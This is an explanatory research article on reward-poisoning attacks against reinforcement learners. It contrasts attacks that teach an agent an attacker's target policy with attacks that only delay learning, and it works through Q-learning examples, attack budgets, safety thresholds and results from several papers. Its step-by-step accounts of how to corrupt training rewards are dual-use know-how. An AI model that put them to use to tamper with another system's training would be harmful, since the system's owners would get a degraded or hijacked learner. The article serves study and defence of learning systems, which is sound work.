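# Attacks that slow learning: how delaying a reinforcement learner differs from teaching it a bad policy

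## What is the difference between misleading a learner and slowing it down?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. After each action, it receives a numerical score and adjusts its behavior. Someone who can tamper with that feedback during training can change what the agent learns. Security research has mostly studied how such tampering affects the agent's behavior once training is over. But tampering can also delay learning without changing the behavior the agent eventually learns. The difference is easiest to see on a task small enough to work out by hand.

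### A five-cell corridor

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

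Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a corridor of five cells as an example. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. An episode (one run through the task) ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives any reward, so the best policy is to go right.

Most MDPs also have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, stepping right is worth 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3 and 0.81 from cell 2. With γ = 0, only the step out of cell 4 has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in cell 3 has no reason to prefer right to left, because it can turn round and collect the same reward later.

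The agent does not know these values at the start. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates them. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

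The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α sets the fraction of that difference by which the update moves the old estimate toward the new one.

Murphy traces a run with α = 1 and a table of zeros. In the first episode the agent moves back and forth and learns nothing until its last step, which sets the entry for going right from cell 4 to 1. The corresponding entry for cell 3 rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and the one for cell 2 rises to 0.81 in the third. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per episode, and after three episodes the highest entry in every cell is the one for going right.

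An agent that always took the highest-valued action might never find out that another action was better. An ε-greedy agent instead takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the favoured action 95% of the time. This can make exploration slow. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows that on a similar corridor, the time an ε-greedy agent needs to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states.

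Q-learning with a table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that updates can overcome any starting error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random fluctuations die out. (Murphy's constant α = 1 works only because nothing in the corridor is random.) This guarantee puts no bound on how long the agent takes to get near the optimal values. It also depends on using a table. Murphy gives a seven-state example in which a related learning rule, with a fitted function in place of the table, produces estimates that grow without limit.

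### Where an attacker can intervene

At each training step, the agent learns from the state it was in, the action it took, the reward and the next state. An attacker may corrupt any of these. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as the usual targets.

In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the agent's rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts the reward r between the environment and the agent and replaces it with r + δ. An attacker does not need to break into a system that gets its rewards from the public, such as a recommender system that learns from clicks or a chatbot that learns from users' reactions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) also considers an attacker who changes the next state, so that the agent learns the wrong consequences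 of its actions.

Other attacks change the timing or order of the data but not its content. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that an attacker has taken over the scheduler of a robot's software and can hold back a reward for a few steps, so that the agent credits it to the wrong action. The attacker's stated goal is to give the agent a bad policy, not to slow its learning. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only the order in which a model saw its training examples. They found that one pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker can be enough to slow learning or wipe out all progress so far. They worked on image and language tasks, not reinforcement learning.

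Every analysis of this kind needs an attack budget, a limit on how much tampering the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues cap the change at each step, requiring |δ| ≤ Δ for some fixed Δ. Sarkar and colleagues cap the number of steps by which a reward can arrive late. A budget may also cap the total change over the whole of training, or the share of the data that the attacker touches. The choice matters because removing one large reward in a million steps changes a tiny share of the data but may still break a per-step limit. The attacker's knowledge also matters, and Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the agent's Q-table at every step. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or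 none "black-box".

### Three learning curves

Suppose we plot the average true reward per episode in the corridor against the number of episodes. The true reward is what the environment gives before anyone tampers with it. The rewards the agent records are unreliable, because under attack they may rise while the agent gets worse at the task.

With no attack, the curve starts at about 1/4. The table starts out all zeros, so the agent breaks ties at random, and a random walk from cell 2 reaches the goal before the dead end one time in four. Within a few successful episodes, the curve climbs close to 1 and stays there. Only the agent's occasional random steps keep it below 1.

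If an attacker adds 2 to the reward whenever the agent enters cell 1, going left is worth 2 from cell 2, 1.8 from cell 3 and 1.62 from cell 4, all more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learns to walk left from everywhere, and the curve falls towards 0 and stays there. In Zhang and colleagues' own corridor, the attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell.

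A different attacker removes the goal's reward the first thirty times the agent gets there. During that time every reward is 0, so every entry in the table stays at 0 and the agent keeps wandering. It reaches the goal in only one episode in four, so thirty arrivals take about 120 episodes. After that, it learns as it would have from the first episode. Its learning curve is the same as without the attack, including the final height, but shifted about 120 episodes to the right.

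The attacker who gives a reward for cell 1 is carrying out a *steering attack*, a training-time attack meant to change the policy the agent ends up with. The policy the attacker wants is called the target policy. The attacker who hides thirty rewards is carrying out a *slowing attack*, which is meant to increase the data, steps or time the agent needs to reach a given performance. Neither name is standard, and researchers have had little need for the second. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) summarizes the field, covering the poisoning of rewards, actions and transitions, and describes the aim throughout as misleading the learned policy.

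The length of the delay depends on how the "given performance" in that definition is measured. Suppose the step size shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the updates to an entry. Each entry is then an average over everything the agent has seen, including the thirty false zeros. The agent in cell 4 prefers the right action from the thirty-first arrival onwards, but its estimate of that action's value does not reach 0.9 until the three-hundredth. The delay is therefore thirty arrivals in the agent's behaviour but three hundred in the accuracy of its estimate.

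Speed and final level also come apart in much larger systems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time training language models by reinforcement learning, and described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the model's score after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is its score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Khatri and colleagues used the formula to compare training methods, but it also suits the distinction between the two attacks. A steering attack lowers A, at least if A measures the true reward. A pure slowing attack leaves A unchanged and raises C_mid or lowers B. Khatri and colleagues found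 that many common design choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affect efficiency and barely change A. Other choices do change it. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that a method that looks better at small scale can end up worse at large scale, so a slow start is not in itself a sign of harm.

### When training stops at a fixed time

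The two aims produce distinct learning curves if training continues indefinitely. But real training stops, usually when the money or time runs out, and the agent keeps the policy it has at that point. If training in the corridor stops after sixty episodes, the unattacked agent reaches the goal nearly every time. The slowed agent still has a table of zeros and reaches it one time in four, while the steered agent hardly ever does. The owner would consider both attacked agents failures, even though the slowed one would have recovered with more training.

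If training has a deadline, an attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly can succeed by slowing its learning. Delay generally cannot produce a particular bad policy, because the attacker does not control what the agent has learned by the time training stops.

Sarkar and colleagues' work shows how easily slowing a learner can be confused with misleading it. They judge the agent by its policy after a fixed number of updates, T. What they call an untargeted attack aims only to make that policy earn little reward, partly by making each update contribute as little as possible to learning. The attack counts as equally successful whether the agent would have recovered by 2T updates or would never have recovered.

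A single score at the end of training does not distinguish the two either. In the formula above, take B = 1 and stop training at the original C_mid, where an undisturbed model has made half of its possible gain. An attack that doubles C_mid reduces that fraction from a half to a third, and so does an attack that leaves the speed alone but removes a third of the possible gain. After ten times as much computation, the undisturbed model has made 91% of the original possible gain, the slowed one 83%, and the one with the lower ceiling 61%. Someone who has recorded the whole curve may be able to distinguish the attacks earlier by fitting and extrapolating it. Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from the first. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used a fixed 200 steps for each reinforcement-learning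 run, found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training data and the kind of task tested.

An attack meant to mislead a learner may also end up only slowing it down. Q-learning with a table converges from any starting table, so once an attacker stops tampering, the corrupted table is just a bad starting point. The agent will return to the best policy if it keeps exploring and its remaining step sizes still add up to infinity. An attacker who rewards the corridor agent for entering cell 1 and then stops has therefore only delayed it. To mislead such an agent permanently, the attacker has to keep tampering or rely on training to end before the agent recovers. Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee, so a temporary attack might do permanent damage.

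### Slower computation and attacks on a finished policy

Learning slowly is different from computing slowly. An agent may need ten times as many episodes, or it may need the usual number while each takes ten times as long because something is slowing the machine. The two can look identical when progress is plotted against hours, but only the first shows up when it is plotted against episodes. Khatri and colleagues measure progress in processor-hours, and one of their larger efficiency gains came from organising the work so that processors were idle less often, which helped the models reach much the same performance ceiling sooner.

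Attackers can also target computation. Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks, in which someone sends a model inputs that make it use more energy or take longer to answer. They class these as attacks on availability, meaning timely and reliable access to a system, and say that such attacks usually do their harm after the model is deployed. An attack that slows learning doesn't fit this scheme well, because it does its harm during training and the finished model may have nothing wrong with it.

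Test-time attacks are different because they happen after training is over. The attacker changes what the agent perceives, for instance by altering a few pixels in a video game so that the agent picks the wrong move. The damage can be severe, but the policy stays the same and there is no learning left to slow down. If an agent keeps learning after release, however, its policy can also be attacked, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

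## Why do most reward-poisoning attacks aim at the final policy?

Research on attacks usually states the attacker's goal as a formula to minimize. In the main papers on reward poisoning, that formula measures the agent's behavior, either how often it departs from a target policy or how much true reward its learned policy earns. Unlike an attacker trying to slow learning, the attacker in these papers wants the agent to learn quickly, because the agent is learning the attacker's policy.

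### Counting the steps off target

Zhang and colleagues list several goals an attacker might have: forcing certain actions, making the agent reach or avoid certain states, or maximizing its regret, which is the total reward it loses during learning compared with always acting optimally. Maximizing regret is the goal closest to slowing learning, since an agent that learns late loses reward until then. But an agent with a permanently bad policy keeps losing reward, so an attacker who wants to maximize regret over a long run would teach it a bad policy if possible.

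Zhang and colleagues set these goals aside and study one they call policy manipulation. Their attacker chooses the changes to the reward that minimize the expected value of

Σ 1[Qₜ ∉ G], summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Qₜ is the agent's Q-table at step t, and G is the set of tables whose highest entries match the target policy. The bracket equals 1 when the table is outside G and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of steps at which the agent's table does not match the target policy. An attack is "feasible" if this expected number is finite. The attacker may care about the agent's policy in only a few "target states".

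The simplest of these attacks is *non-adaptive*, meaning that the change to the reward depends only on the agent's latest move and not on what the agent has learned. The attacker starts from the true optimal values, raises the value of every target action by Δ/(1 + γ), where Δ is again the attacker's per-step limit, and lowers the value of every competing action in the target states by the same amount. The attacker then computes the reward function that would make these altered values correct and gives the agent those rewards. The agent therefore faces an unchanging task whose best policy is the attacker's, so the convergence guarantee for Q-learning implies that it will learn that policy.

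An *adaptive* attack also reads the Q-table. When the agent takes an action, the attacker computes the reward that will give the target action the highest Q-value at the next update, if the limit Δ allows it. But the target policy may lead the agent away from states where it has not yet learned the target action. In Zhang and colleagues' corridor, the attacker wants the agent to hit the wall in the leftmost cell and walk right in every other cell. An agent that has already learned to walk right will hardly ever visit the leftmost cell, so the attacker first teaches it to walk left, then to hit the wall, and only then to walk right in the cells in between. In general, the attack starts with the target states farthest from the start, so that what the agent has already learned does not keep it from reaching the remaining ones.

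On a five-state corridor with Δ = 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed 30.4 steps, and a version that Zhang and colleagues improved by reinforcement learning needed 13. Comparing the first two figures overstates the benefit of adaptivity, because the attacks had different limits. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks at equal limits, the adaptive ones did much better at Δ = 1 but no better than the non-adaptive ones at Δ = 0.1, because an attacker that can barely change the rewards gains little from reading the Q-table.

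### Speed as the attacker's cost

The gap between the two kinds of attack widens as the task grows. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to try everything by itself, and that exploration is exponentially slow. Zhang and colleagues calculate this wait for a corridor of n cells. If the agent explores on one step in ten, the wait grows roughly as (0.95/0.05)ⁿ⁻¹, so each extra cell multiplies it by about 19.

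For the adaptive attack, they prove that the expected number of steps off target is at most

k·|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, ε is the probability of a random action, and D is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, by the quickest route. In a grid world where episodes are not too long, this is polynomial in the number of states, but only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and Δ is large enough never to get in the attacker's way. The exponential has not gone away. It has moved from the number of states to the number of target states: with two actions and ε = 0.1, each further target state multiplies the second term by 20.

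The bound for non-adaptive attacks shows that exponentially many steps are enough, but not that every such attack needs them. The evidence that they do need them comes from the corridor calculation and an experiment on corridors of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2. In the experiment, the number of steps needed by the best non-adaptive attack Zhang and colleagues could find grew exponentially with corridor length, while the number needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

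So this literature contains a detailed theory of learning speed, but the theory covers how long an attacker needs to teach the agent a bad policy, rather than how long the agent takes to learn a good one. A result such as "exponentially slow" describes how long the agent's owner is safe from the bad policy.

### The cheapest change that makes a policy optimal

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* turns the problem around. Instead of fixing the attacker's power and asking how fast the attack works, it fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest change to the task. In the simplest version the agent does no trial and error at all. It receives a full description of the task and computes the best policy. The attacker alters the rewards beforehand, and solves:

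minimize ‖R − R̄‖ such that the target policy scores at least ε more than every other policy.

R̄ is the true reward function, R the altered one, and ε is now a safety margin, not an exploration rate. The score is the long-run average reward per step.

With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies, but the paper proves that the target policy only has to beat its "neighbors", the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. That leaves 100 comparisons. Each is a linear constraint on the rewards, so the problem is convex and standard software can find the best solution. A solution always exists because the attacker can punish every unwanted action as heavily as necessary.

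Changing the transitions (where each action leads) is harder than changing the rewards, because the problem is no longer convex and may have no solution. For instance, if every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent goes. In a test with four states and two actions, reward attacks worked at every margin tried, from 0 to 1, while transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. Finding the best reward attack took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for an approximate transition attack. With 100 states, the times were 0.8 and 157 seconds.

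When the agent learns by trial and error, the attacker feeds it rewards from the altered task. The attacker now wants the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy to shrink to zero. The paper bounds the number of such steps by a multiple of the agent's regret in the altered task, plus a constant. If the regret grows with the square root of time, a run a hundred times longer raises this bound only about tenfold.

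Against a learning agent, the smallest change to the reward function may not require the least tampering over time. That change may alter the rewards for the target actions themselves, so the attacker has to keep tampering for as long as the agent takes them. A larger change that affects only the unwanted actions requires no tampering once the agent stops taking them. In simulations with UCRL, a learning algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its regret, the amount of tampering per step fell towards zero under the second design, while the total under the first grew in proportion to time.

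A fast learner is therefore a better victim. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the learner's efficiency will "backfire". Their attacker faces a series of agents and at first knows nothing about the task or the agents' algorithms. The attacker minimizes an average, over all agents and steps, of

|r − r′| + λ · 1[the action departs from the target policy]

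where r is the true reward, r′ the altered one, and λ the price of each departure.

To gather information, this attacker sets the earliest agents' rewards to 0 or 1 by coin toss, regardless of what they do. Because no action is then better than any other, the agents keep exploring and the attacker can record how the task works. The random rewards also completely prevent these agents from learning, although Rakhsha and colleagues do not present them that way. The formula adds a penalty of λ for each departure from the target policy during this period, whereas an attacker who wanted delay would count the period as a success.

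### When any bad policy will do

Some attackers in this literature have no particular policy in mind. The one in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) only wants the agent to end up performing badly. The attacker minimizes V, the true performance of the best policy the agent learns during training, while changing any one reward by at most B and changing rewards on at most C steps. The attacker knows neither the agent's algorithm nor how the environment works, and can't store past observations to learn from them.

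With so little knowledge, the attacker can't compute a worst policy, so Xu and colleagues use random ones. In their "action evasion" attack, the attacker picks a random policy and penalizes the agent whenever its action is close to the one that policy prescribes. In a maze, this closes off one random direction at each junction, and at some junction the closed direction is probably the only way out. Their "action inducing" attack penalizes every action except those close to the random policy's. In both attacks, the agent soon learns to avoid the penalties, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene.

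In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. An agent trained for 600,000 steps with the algorithm SAC reached a score of 3,496 without an attack. When the attacker used action evasion on at most 2% of steps, the best policy the agent found at any point in training scored an average of 55 over ten runs. With a limit of 1% it scored 2,220, and with 0.5% it scored 3,335, so most of the damage appeared over a narrow range of budgets. Action inducing was much weaker here, and left the agent at 2,901 even with the 2% budget. The attacks failed in some settings, including a Moon-landing game with one type of Q-learning network.

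Training stopped at a fixed point, so a score of 55 does not show whether the agent would have recovered after the attacker's budget ran out.

The definitions that Xu and colleagues use can also hide a delay altogether. They call an attack "trivial" if the agent still learns a policy about as good as it would have learned without interference. An attack that made the agent take five times as long, but let it finish before training ended, would therefore be trivial. In one example, they consider an attacker who adds a fixed amount to the reward at random times, and prove that if all episodes have the same length, this does not change which policies are best. Such an attack can do damage only by slowing learning, but their main measure is the best score, which doesn't reflect how long the agent took to reach it.

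Despite its name, the reward-delay attack described earlier also targets the final policy. Sarkar and colleagues tested it on the video games Pong and Breakout with two goals, making the agent learn either a policy that earns little or one that keeps the paddle still in chosen situations. When rewards arrived up to eight steps late, the agent's score stayed near −21 in Pong, the worst possible, and near zero in Breakout. Randomly shuffling the rewards did almost as much harm as their designed attack, and allowing delays of sixteen steps added very little.

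A simple defense is to stamp each reward with its time, so that the attacker can drop or postpone rewards but not reorder them. Even with this defense, the score in Pong was about −20. Agents that already played well also lost their skill quickly once the attack began, which would not happen if the attack only slowed learning. Making the agent hold still was harder, and the designed attack did clearly better at this goal than random delays.

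The attack continued throughout training, so the experiments don't show how quickly the agent would have learned once the rewards were on time again. The curves therefore aren't clear evidence of slowdown, even though they look like those of an agent that has stopped learning.

### A test for which policies an attacker can teach

The newest theoretical work still studies attacks aimed at the final policy. Earlier work mostly gave sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed, but *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in linear MDPs. In these tasks, a list of numbers (features) describes each state-action pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Two actions with similar features must have similar rewards. An attacker who has to respect this structure can't punish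 one action without also affecting others, and for some target policies no suitable set of rewards exists.

A task is "attackable" for a given target policy if, against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but o(T) of T episodes at a total cost of o(T), where o(T) means an amount that grows more slowly than T. Whether a task is attackable can be determined by solving a convex program for ε*, the largest margin by which altered rewards could make the target actions better than the alternatives. The program limits the size of the altered rewards and leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything when the learner follows the target policy. The task is attackable if and only if ε* is above zero. Otherwise it is "intrinsically robust", and standard learning algorithms resist any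 attack whose cost grows more slowly than T. For tasks with a separate table entry for every state and action, the program recovers Zhang and colleagues' threshold for a successful non-adaptive attack.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, which they first approximated as linear. The attacks aimed to make a two-legged robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay out sideways. The attack reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the program predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure. These are good results for an approximation, but the measure of success is rough because it compares the weights of two neural networks, and networks with different weights can behave alike. The guarantee covers the linear approximation, not the original task.

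A task that is robust in this sense, and so provably safe from a given target policy, can still be easy to slow down. Suppose that in the five-cell corridor described earlier, where a wandering agent finds the goal in one episode out of four, an attacker hides the first √T goal rewards in a run of T episodes. If T is a million, the attacker hides 1,000 rewards and wastes about 4,000 episodes. Both numbers grow more slowly than T, so neither affects whether the task meets the definition of attackable.

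### Reasons for the focus

None of these papers explains why it leaves out attacks on learning speed, but the reasons they give for what they did study suggest part of the answer.

The most practical reason is that a final policy can be studied without following the whole course of learning. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier attacks the change to the reward depended only on the state and action, a restriction that guarantees that Q-learning converges and "makes the analysis easier". Xu and colleagues likewise keep their false rewards fixed over time so that they can predict what an unknown agent will do. An attack on speed can't be simplified this way, because it targets the course of learning itself. This explanation is an inference, and it has limits. Zhang and colleagues' own adaptive attack follows the agent's learning closely. With neural networks, the final policy is also hard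 to study. Sarkar and colleagues point out that an attacker can only truly evaluate it after long training, so they devised substitute goals that the attacker could check at every step.

Success is also easier to define for a target policy, although this too is mostly an inference. In the offline problem, the attack succeeds if the target policy is optimal in the altered task. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* notes that the goal is harder to define for an agent that is still learning, since it may never settle on one policy, but counting departures from the target solves this well enough. Defining a delay requires choosing a level of performance, a unit of time and an undisturbed run for comparison, and the measured delay can change with each choice.

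One reason given in the literature is lasting damage. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that poisoning has a long-term effect, while the harm from a test-time attack ends as soon as the attack stops. This is a good argument for studying attacks on training, but a weaker one for steering the learner to a bad policy rather than slowing it down, since a Q-learning agent that keeps learning can recover from a bad policy too. The examples in this literature probably matter as much as the argument. Rakhsha and colleagues describe a seller who posts fake purchases so that a shopping site will promote a product, and Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks. Attackers like these want a specific behavior, so making the recommender or chatbot learn more slowly would be of no use to them.

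Finally, researchers studying attacks could use existing mathematics. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) note in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the earlier paper, that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, with the attacker as the teacher. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher can best choose what a learner sees. Work on how to pay an agent to adopt a desired policy goes back at least to 2008. It was natural to take over the question of how to produce a desired policy along with the methods, though no one in these papers gives this as their reason.

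The same tradition includes reward shaping, which can change how fast an agent learns without changing its best policy. Several of these papers mention it, but only as a way to help the agent. Zhang and colleagues remark that their framework would suit a teacher who wants an agent to learn the optimal policy as soon as possible. Such a teacher would let G be the set of tables that produce the optimal policy and minimize the same sum, which an attacker trying to slow learning would maximize. But an attacker strong enough to steer the agent could make the sum infinite by never letting it learn that policy. To describe only delay, the problem must also require the sum to stay finite, or limit the attacker to a budget too small to keep the agent from the optimal policy forever.

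## What can an attacker do who is too weak to change the final policy?

An attacker who can change each reward only slightly may be unable to teach the agent a bad policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate a threshold for Δ, the most the attacker can change the reward at each step, below which a Q-learning agent eventually learns the best policy whatever the attacker does. Below this threshold, the attacker can still delay the agent, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

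### A band around the true values

Their theorem assumes the conditions under which Q-learning with a table normally converges. If no reward changes by more than Δ, then with probability 1 there is some step N after which every entry of the table satisfies

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

where Q* is the table of true optimal values. The width of the band is a geometric sum: an attacker who adds Δ to every reward forever adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) to the value of every action.

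The proof compares the agent with two imaginary ones that make exactly the same moves. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, the other the true reward minus Δ. The attacker can't produce a reward outside that range, and a higher reward or a higher next value never makes a Q-learning update come out lower. The real agent's entries therefore stay between those of the imaginary agents at every step. The imaginary agents face unchanging tasks, so the ordinary convergence guarantee applies to them, and their tables settle at the two edges of the band. (Strictly, the real table may stay outside the band by an amount that shrinks to zero, so the statement needs a little slack. The slack makes no difference to what follows.)

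The safety threshold takes one more step. Suppose that in some state the best action is worth g more than the second-best; g is the action gap. At worst, the attacker pushes the best action down by Δ/(1 − γ) and the other one up by the same amount. After step N, the agent's estimates still differ by at least g − 2Δ/(1 − γ), up to the slack, and this is positive if Δ < (1 − γ)g/2. The smallest gap in any state gives the threshold for the whole task:

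Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest action gap) / 2

If Δ is below Δ₁, the agent eventually prefers the best action everywhere.

In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is in cell 3, where going right is worth 0.9 and going left and then turning back is worth 0.729. Δ₁ is therefore about 0.0086, less than a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues report 0.0069 for their own corridor.

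These thresholds are conservative, because an attacker who inflates the estimated value of the future after one action usually inflates it after the competing action too. Zhang and colleagues prove that their non-adaptive attack works on their corridor above 0.132, and in simulations attacks also succeeded at 0.1. Their results do not establish what an attacker can do between 0.0069 and 0.1.

They also give a weaker certificate with a threshold, Δ₂, that has the same form as Δ₁ but uses the largest amount that the target policy's action gives up in any state. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't hold the agent to the target policy, but between Δ₁ and Δ₂ the agent may still never settle on the best policy. The owner can be sure that any harm is temporary only below Δ₁.

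All of this depends on a limit on the size of each change. Without one, an attacker who can corrupt only a few rewards can still change the final policy. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) study an attacker who can replace a small random share ε of the rewards with any numbers. Ordinary Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of a different task, which can be arbitrarily far from the true ones. In their example, one action gives a reward of d and the other −d, and false rewards of about 2d/ε with the signs reversed are enough to swap the two actions' values. With d = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that means a false reward of size 20 on one step in a hundred.

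### Two options and a shrinking gap

An invented example with one state and two options shows how long a learner can take to settle on the right policy under such an attack. Both options give random rewards between 0 and 1, and the better one gives 0.2 more on average. There are no future rewards to consider, so γ = 0 and the threshold is 0.1. The attacker lowers every reward from the better option by 0.08 and raises every reward from the worse one by 0.08. The better option still looks better by 0.04 on average, so the certificate covers the final choice.

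Suppose the learner tries each option n times and picks the one with the higher average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded observations strays far from its mean. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives it by showing that a quantity confined to an interval of width 1 has tails no heavier, in a precise sense, than those of a bell curve with variance 1/4. The difference between two independent quantities of this kind corresponds to a variance of 1/2, and the chance of ranking the options wrongly is then at most

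exp(−n × gap²)

To push this below 1%, the learner needs n ≥ ln(100)/gap². That is 116 tries of each option without the attack and 2,879 with it, about 25 times as many, because the attack has made the gap five times smaller. (Adding a constant moves the range of the rewards but doesn't widen it, so the inequality still applies.)

In general the ratio is 1/(1 − Δ/Δ₁)², which has no upper limit as Δ approaches the threshold:

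| Change to each reward | Gap the learner sees | Tries of each option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 116 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 461 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 2,879 | 25 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 11,513 | 100 |
| 0.099 | 0.002 | 1,151,293 | 10,000 |

The final choice is certified safe in every row.

These sample sizes are sufficient for any rewards between 0 and 1, but a learner may need fewer. If the options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise, a normal approximation gives about 65 tries of each option without the attack and 1,620 with it. The ratio is still 25, and it doesn't depend on using Hoeffding's inequality. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves lower bounds on the number of tries that any reliable method needs. For two options with normally distributed rewards, the bound grows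 with the inverse square of the gap. Under this attack, the task looks like an ordinary one with a gap of 0.04, so a better way of averaging won't help unless it can tell tampered rewards from true ones.

The delay depends on noise in the rewards. If each option always gave the same reward, trying each one once would show the learner which is best, with or without the attack.

If the learner has a deadline, the delay makes a wrong final choice more likely. With the 0.6 and 0.4 options, a learner that stops after trying each one 116 times picks the wrong one in about 0.1% of runs without the attack and in about 27% with it.

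To do this, the attacker has to tamper in every round. Over 2,879 tries of each option, the attacker alters 5,758 rewards by a total of about 460. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart, which also helps limit the slowdown. If the true gap were 0.4, the same attack would raise the number of tries only from 29 to 80.

### When the agent chooses what to try

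The example assumes that the learner tries both options equally often. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this is close to the best plan for finding the better of two options, at least when the rewards are all-or-nothing. But a reinforcement learner is usually meant to earn reward while it learns, so it favors whichever option looks best so far. Suppose it gives 95% of its rounds to one option, as an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 does. Learning then takes longer because the learner needs more rounds to collect enough samples of the other option. The same calculation gives about 1,200 rounds in total without the attack, up from 232, and about 30,000 with it, up from 5,758. The attack multiplies the learning time by the same factor as before, but it now adds some 29,000 rounds instead of 5,500.

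This calculation also treats the number of tries as fixed in advance, but an adaptive learner decides what to try next from the rewards it has seen. The usual remedy is to require the error bound to hold at every point up to the last round T, which adds a factor that grows with log T. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), describes a standard such method called active arm elimination. It tries the options in turn and permanently drops one when its average is clearly lower than another's. The method needs on the order of log(T)/gap² tries to drop a worse option, so shrinking the gap to a fifth of its size still multiplies the number of tries by 25.

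With several states, the attacker can also influence where the agent goes. In the five-cell corridor with ε = 0.1, an attacker limited to 0.008 is just under the threshold. It adds 0.008 to the reward for stepping right from cell 2 and for stepping left from cells 3 and 4, and subtracts 0.008 from the reward for stepping right from cell 3. In about half of all runs, the agent happens to step into the goal on its first visit to cell 4. In the rest, it starts pacing between cells 2 and 3, and only its random steps take it any farther. It then needs about 820 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 12 for an agent that wanders at random. The attack works even though the corridor has no noise to hide it, because small rewards attract an agent that has not yet found the large one. Once the agent has reached the goal and learned the way there, the added rewards are too small to hold it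 back.

### When the attacker stops early

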